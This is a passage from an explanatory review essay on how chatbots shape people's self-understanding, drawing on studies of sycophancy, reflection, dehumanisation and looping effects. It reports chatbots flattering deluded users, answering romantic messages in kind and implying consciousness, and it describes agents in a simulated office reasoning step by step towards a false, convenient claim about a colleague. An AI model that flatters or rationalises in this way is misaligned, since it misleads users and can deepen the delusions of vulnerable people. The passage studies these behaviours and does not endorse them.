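It is hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot was leading the other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to do the same within three messages, and more likely to imply that it was conscious. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more inclined to romance.

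These records can't show how often chatbots cause delusions. All 19 people had signs of delusional thinking because the researchers left out records without such signs. Even if every deluded user had a flattering chatbot, most people with a flattering chatbot might be fine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 10,000 becomes deluded, and that the chatbot flatters all of these users and half of everyone else. Then a flattered user's chance of delusion is about one in 5,000.

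The records don't show how much flattery ordinary users receive either. If chatbots also told contented users that their ideas were historic in 37.5% of messages, flattery alone could hardly explain why these 19 people became ill. A useful comparison group would be people who talked to the same chatbots just as much and came to no harm. Another limitation is that most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, although the researchers also found sycophancy and delusions in conversations with GPT-5.

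### People who use chatbots to reflect

Other people seek out chatbots to think about their lives, and they value the experience. Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* is based on diaries, interviews and focus groups with such users. The participants know the chatbot is neither "real" nor "intelligent", but say the feelings it brings up in them are genuine. Some would rather talk to a close friend or a mental health professional but don't feel they can. The researchers are often the first people to hear about these conversations.

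Interviews like these can reveal things people get from a chatbot that a loneliness score would miss, but they can't establish whether someone understands themselves better. Suppose a man says a chatbot helped him see that he quarrels with his brother because he felt overlooked as a child. The explanation may be true, or it may just be a plausible story that puts him in a good light. He would probably feel the same relief either way, and people are often wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. Researchers could test the explanation by asking his brother, or by checking whether it helps the man predict when the next quarrel will start.

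Some experimental evidence suggests that a single reflective conversation can have a lasting benefit. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) randomly assigned people who had been through a breakup either to one session with a chatbot designed to reframe their beliefs or to questionnaires alone. It reports a sustained reduction in distress, with a main follow-up after seven days and a more exploratory one after a month. But feeling less upset about a breakup is different from understanding it. The comparison group also did no guided reflection, so a sheet of good questions might have worked as well as the chatbot.

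The idea that a chatbot can change the story people tell about their lives is based more on theory than on data. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) is a philosophical paper and reports no experiment or interviews. It compares a chatbot with a diary. Both help people put their experiences into words, but a chatbot also replies and asks questions, so it can take the role of another person in helping to shape the user's account of who they are. Researchers could test this by collecting people's life stories before and after several months of such conversations and comparing them with the stories of people who kept a diary.

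The effects may also differ from person to person. In *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) combine a review of earlier research with a survey of 277 active users of AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. They argue that whether loneliness leads to intimacy with a companion depends on the user's age and attachment style, or how they usually approach close relationships. For example, someone who constantly fears being left might want something different from a chatbot than someone who finds closeness uncomfortable. The survey covered only active users, so it can't show what happened to people who tried a companion and stopped using it.

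## Arguments about what models do to human self-understanding

The trials mostly measured how people felt. Some philosophers and social scientists make the broader claim that living with language models may change what people think a human being is. They rely mainly on argument because nobody can run a trial on a whole culture, though experiments can test some steps in the argument.

The concern is much older than chatbots. For *The Second Self* (1984), the sociologist Sherry Turkle spent years observing and interviewing people who used early home computers and electronic toys. Children argued about whether a toy that played noughts and crosses could cheat, and many decided people were special because they had feelings. Some adults instead began to describe themselves as machines. Turkle later recalled a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who disagreed with Freud about why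 a chairman had opened a meeting by declaring it closed. Freud thought the chairman wanted the meeting to be over, but the student thought it was just a small processing error, because a computer might store "closed" as "open" with a minus sign in front.

*Artefacts of Change*, a philosophical paper on humanoid robots, predicts that people may look for new traits that set them apart from machines, or may come to see themselves as more mechanical.

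### The mirror argument

The philosopher Shannon Vallor's *The AI Mirror* (2024) contains the best-known argument that models could narrow people's idea of themselves. In *Inaugural Lecture*, Vallor compares the learning algorithm to polished glass, the training data to light, and a model's answers to the image in the glass. In Vallor's view, a reflection of a mind doesn't think, just as a face in a mirror has no warmth or depth.

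1. A model's answers come from patterns in what people have already written and done.
2. That record covers some people much better than others, and it stops at the present.
3. People increasingly ask models who they are and how they should live, and they take the answers as objective.
4. People can only work towards a way of living that they can imagine.

Vallor concludes that people who depend on models for self-knowledge will tend to repeat the past and underestimate what they could become. Graeff (2025), in *The AI Mirror book review*, quotes Vallor's warning in the book that "when we can no longer know ourselves, we can no longer govern ourselves". Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror by Shannon Vallor*, writes that this matters to Vallor because problems such as climate change require people to transform themselves.

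To support the first premise, Vallor asked chatbots for styles of art that nobody has invented, and they suggested familiar ones, such as bio-sculpture. Most people would fail that test too. Bernstein (2025), in a review also titled *The AI Mirror*, objects that newer models have surpassed the book's account of what machines can do. The claim that models can only return thoughts people have already had is out of date. However, according to *AI & relationships*, a set of notes on the book, Vallor accepts that models can produce novelty but denies that they can remake themselves, as a songwriter does by abandoning an earlier style.

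The argument would work with a weaker premise. Developers can reward a model for finding a new proof because a computer can check it. There is no similar check on a model's account of what a shy person can expect from life, so that account may stay close to what people have usually written about shyness.

The mirror comparison has other weaknesses. A mirror has nothing like the emotion patterns that change Claude's behaviour, or the post-training through which a company influences what its chatbot tells people about themselves. A developer who wants an encouraging assistant may produce one that tells shy people they can change, even if older books say they can't. That could widen people's idea of themselves, but it would also give a few companies a lot of influence over that idea.

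Story doubts that people will keep mistaking the reflection for a mind. Arthur Conan Doyle believed in photographs of fairies in the 1920s, but people have since learned what photographs can't prove. The comparison is less reassuring about advice, because someone who accepts a chatbot's account of their character may never learn of any mistakes in it. A fake photograph is more likely to be exposed, as the fairy pictures were when the cousins who took them admitted the hoax in 1983. Knowing that the adviser is a machine may not help much either, since it didn't weaken the adviser's influence in the experiments on quarrels.

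Even if all four premises are true, looking at the past need not trap anyone in it. Story points out that memoirs and histories also show people their past, and that people use them to understand which parts of it still influence them. Vallor partly agrees. *The AI Mirror* (Smith and Bakiner, 2025), another review of Vallor's book, describes its contrast between Narcissus, who fell in love with his reflection, and Prudentia, the Roman figure of practical wisdom, who uses a mirror to examine herself. The conclusion therefore depends on whether people treat a model's answer as final. Vallor complains that chatbots fill people's minds with instant answers and almost never reply "why don't you tell me?" That is a design fault that developers could fix.

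### Whether AI lowers people's view of humans

Vallor told Nautilus that after talks arguing that AI has no mind, someone in the audience replies that people don't have much of one either, and that "we're just matching patterns". This is the belief that *LLMorphism* describes. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor blames it on talk of "superhuman" AI, arguing that calling a machine superhuman because it does economically valuable tasks better than people do makes such tasks the measure of a human being.

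People who go to lectures on AI are an unusual sample, though. Someone can also believe the brain is a machine without thinking it is simple. Experiments provide better evidence, and they have found both reactions Turkle saw.

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that reading about AI made people put more weight on what sets them apart from it. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they listed 20 human attributes. People share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, remembering things and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love. About 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or how remarkable trees are, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential, but did not rate the shared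 ones as less essential, as the researchers had expected they would.

Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect" and report it across four experiments with nearly 5,000 people. They collected their data shortly before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they ask whether regular users would still react this way. Their list of distinctively human attributes may also need revising, since many people would now say that a chatbot has a personality. If people redefine what is distinctively human each time a machine gains a human ability, their idea of a human being will depend on what machines do badly.

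*AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) found that a machine that seems to have feelings can lower people's view of humans. The paper suggests that people put such a machine in the same mental category as humans but still see it as less than fully human, which pulls their judgement of humans down towards it. Thinking about one corrupt politician lowers trust in politicians generally in much the same way. The table shows three of the paper's experiments, one of which measured two outcomes.

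| People | What the two groups saw | Outcome | Machine with apparent feelings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh treatment of workers (1–7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| 651 | A description of a virtual therapist, or of a program that analyses surveys | Dehumanisation of people in general (1–7) | 3.12 | 2.86 |
| 280 | An article on AI's emotional abilities, or on its emotional limits | Humanness of a typical person (0–100) | 77.8 | 83.4 |
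| Same 280 | Same articles | Chose an Amazon gift card | 65% | 52% |

The harsh treatment included giving factory workers shakes instead of meals and housing them in capsule rooms. People read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card as the prize in a draw.

Another experiment, with 451 people, tested the explanation. The dancing robot again led to more dehumanisation than the parkour robot, but it led to less when both robots were described as having X-ray vision and other powers that no person has. If people had simply felt inferior to the machine, the added powers should have increased dehumanisation.

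The effects are small, and Kim and McGill measured them within minutes. The experiment with articles also had no neutral version. One article said that AI lacks "intrinsic human empathy", which may have raised its readers' opinion of humans, as the AI effect would predict. The enthusiastic article might also have made a technology company's gift card more appealing than Costco's. The therapist experiment is more convincing because its comparison group read only a plain description of a survey program. Kim and McGill also used a home-workout device to repeat their result on the treatment of workers. Support was higher when the description emphasised the device's encouraging messages rather than its measurements (2.89 against 2.46).

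Both sets of results can be true. Santoro and Monin asked which attributes matter to being human, while Kim and McGill mostly asked how human other people seem. Someone might decide that warmth is what makes us human and also find a cashier a little less warm.

*Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) found a similar split. In its online survey (summarised by pilyoung under the same title), 133 people answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answers to difficult questions. Afterwards, they rated their own capacities to act and to feel higher, but considered those capacities less uniquely human. This design can't rule out that people simply answer differently the second time. None of these studies followed people long enough to show a lasting change, but the Oxford Internet Institute's longer trial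 may.

### Looping effects

The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how a description of people can become true because people respond to it. A person who learns of a classification may start to act differently, unlike an electron, which stays the same when physicists reclassify it. Experts may then revise the classification to fit the new behavior. Hacking called this a looping effect.

One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality. In a 2006 essay, *Making Up People*, he recalled that a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, in patients who had two or three personalities. More unhappy people then developed the symptoms, and within a decade the average patient had 17 personalities. These patients changed what psychiatrists expected of later ones.

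A model's description of what people are like could start a similar loop. People would have to believe the description, act on it, and then write about their lives in text used to train later models. The output of those models would have to repeat the description in more confident terms.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells recently divorced people that most people in their position avoid their friends for a year. Omar had meant to ring his friends, but now he takes his reluctance to call them as normal, stays at home and later posts about his year alone. If enough people do the same, the claim becomes true, and a researcher who checks it against a survey will find nothing wrong. In the feedback loop that Glickman and Sharot studied, by contrast, people's bias about a set of faces doesn't change the faces, so their judgments remain wrong.

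The evidence for the first step is weak, because the shifts in self-description and values after a single conversation were small or brief. The patients Hacking wrote about also had far more to respond to than a passing remark, including a diagnosis, doctors who specialised in it and television programmes about people like them. A chatbot's description would probably need similar support from a clinic, school or employer before many people organised their lives around it.

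*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how people interact with computers, lists 62 works that raise concerns about identity, authorship or self-perception, including the concern that stereotyped output may change how people see themselves. The number of works doesn't measure how many people have changed. For now, the clearest feedback loop affects the models, since text about AI assistants helps shape the next generation of them.

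Researchers could look for a human loop by choosing a label that chatbots use much more often than people used to. They could then check whether regular chatbot users adopt the label before their behaviour changes, and whether later models describe such people differently.

### The self-authorship argument

The idea that people are predictable could also become truer if talking to machines made them more predictable. Inci Toral-Manson of the University of Birmingham and colleagues in Denmark and Sweden argue in the journal *AI & Society* that this might happen. Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026) describes their argument, which concerns people's authorship of their own lives, meaning how far they decide for themselves who they are and put it into their own words.

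1. People form and revise their idea of themselves through social encounters, which include disagreement.
2. Social chatbots react more predictably and agreeably than people do.
3. People who use them often adjust themselves to suit what the machine can handle.

The paper concludes that frequent users may gradually become more machine-like and less able to direct their own lives, a condition it calls "robotoid humanness". Its first premise comes from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. A person's self-image, in this theory, is also a set of predictions. A friend who says "you always do this" may force a correction, while a chatbot that agrees with everything leaves the self-image unchanged.

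The researchers think three conditions would speed this up. The first is AI that predicts what people want from what they wanted before. *The Intercepted Self*, which makes a related argument, gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that chooses someone's dish at a new restaurant, their outfit and the partner they are meeting there. The second is people letting AI write their emails, job applications and dating profiles. The third is "pseudo-intimacy", in which affirmation on demand feels like a relationship.

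The experiments on sycophancy support the second premise, at least when chatbots are compared with strangers. But developers could make chatbots less agreeable, and Leuenberger's *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* proposes letting users adjust how agreeable they are. The argument also assumes that chatbots replace human reactions, but a woman who chats to one for 20 minutes every night may still have a sister who criticizes her when she is being unreasonable.

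The third premise is weaker. Toral-Manson supports it by noting that people speak differently to voice assistants, write job applications for screening software and avoid certain words so that nobody mistakes their writing for a chatbot's. But adults also speak differently to toddlers without becoming childish, and a writer who avoids words that chatbots often use is trying to be less like them.

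There is more evidence about letting AI do the writing. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) cites experiments in which people felt less like the author of an email when it contained more AI suggestions, and felt no ownership of text that AI had written entirely. This fits the paper's prediction of a growing gap between the self people present and the self they experience. It doesn't show that the experienced self narrows, and people may be less likely to adopt a text's description of them if they don't regard the text as theirs.

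Young people may be more at risk, because they are still working out who they are. A 17-year-old who has a chatbot write her university application may never ask herself why she gave up the violin. *AI-Mediated Self* raises this concern about tasks that normally make people explore their identity.

The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* says the research "has found" effects on self-perception, but according to Nautilus the paper is theoretical. The researchers propose experiments to test whether people express themselves more clearly, consistently and predictably after repeated conversations with AI. The experiments should include a group that talks to human strangers, because people adapt to one another too. They should also measure how people write to their friends, because a change that appeared only in messages to the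 chatbot would be a habit of using a tool, like typing keywords into a search engine.

### Recognising ourselves in a machine

A hopeful argument is that people may learn to recognise their own biases and excuses by seeing them in models. Models reproduce some of these faults, and people spot them more easily in others than in themselves.

An experiment on simpler algorithms supports part of this. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) had people make decisions, such as rating rental listings, and later showed them the decisions of an algorithm that had supposedly learned from theirs. People saw more bias in the algorithm's decisions than in their own, even when the two were identical, and were more willing to correct decisions they attributed to the algorithm. They saw about as much bias in other people's decisions as in the algorithm's.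 The algorithm helped by letting them look at their own decisions as if someone else had made them.

But people who see the bias in the algorithm might conclude only that algorithms are biased, without accepting that the bias is their own. To complete the argument, researchers would have to show that people judge the next set of listings more fairly.

Current chatbots are also a poor guide to many human biases. The newest ones make few of the classic errors about probability, and some show the framing effect in reverse, so a user who studied their mistakes might learn more about chatbots than about people.

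Excuses look more promising. In the simulated office, agents wrote out how they got from "Alice is unprepared" to "Alice is a good fit", and a reader can follow each convenient step. People rarely see this happen in someone else's mind. The written reasoning may not be what produced the claim, but that matters less here, because readers can also learn how they deceive themselves from a character in a novel. The agent's reasoning would still have to be more useful than fiction. To test this, researchers could give one group an agent's reasoning and another group a short story about the same excuse, then compare how honestly people explained a failure of their own a week later.

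Vallor has a broader hope that the limits of AI might remind people what they value in human thought, much as many people came to value cooking more after microwave ovens became common. The AI effect is consistent with this, but a higher rating for "having relationships" doesn't show that people's relationships have improved.

### What chatbots add to novels and horoscopes

A sceptic can reply to all these arguments that people have always borrowed ideas about themselves. Readers compare themselves with characters in novels, and people who have never read Freud talk about their egos. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, taken largely from an astrology book, and told them that each sketch was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy at 4.26 out of 5. If people will accept such a generic description, anyone who claims that chatbots pose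 a new danger needs to show what chatbots add.

Language models reach many people. Nautilus cites surveys in which just over half of American adults and about two-thirds of teenagers had used a chatbot. But horoscopes and television also reached millions, and a larger audience does not change the influence on each person.

Sourati (2026) argues that as more people rely on the same few models, their writing and reasoning will become more alike. The most relevant data come from *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues), which compared personal statements that 372,793 applicants wrote for American college admissions before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The later statements used more varied words to express less varied ideas. The similarity is hard to notice because each statement looks original.

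But the study compares periods, so other changes, such as the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on race in admissions, may have affected what applicants wrote. Applicants also write personal statements to impress, so they may describe themselves in more similar ways without thinking of themselves as more similar. The experiment on values found no sign that people who discussed a dilemma with a chatbot converged on the same priorities.

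A chatbot's most distinctive feature is that it fits its answers to the person. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, point out that, unlike earlier digital media, language models adapt to what people tell them and simulate empathy. A novel can't ask about the reader's life. Friends and therapists can, but they differ from one another, so their influence doesn't push everyone the same way. A chatbot can respond to personal details as closely as a friend does while being a single source for millions of people, and no earlier influence on self-understanding has combined the two to this extent.

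Forer's method could show whether it matters that a description fits its reader. Researchers could have a chatbot write a description of each regular user from their past conversations. Some users would receive their own description, some another user's, and some Forer's original text, but all would be told that the description was personal. If people accepted all three equally and changed just as little afterwards, the sceptic would be right to compare a chatbot to a horoscope. If people changed more after reading their own, researchers would then need to find out whether the description had revealed something about them or had only been easier to believe.
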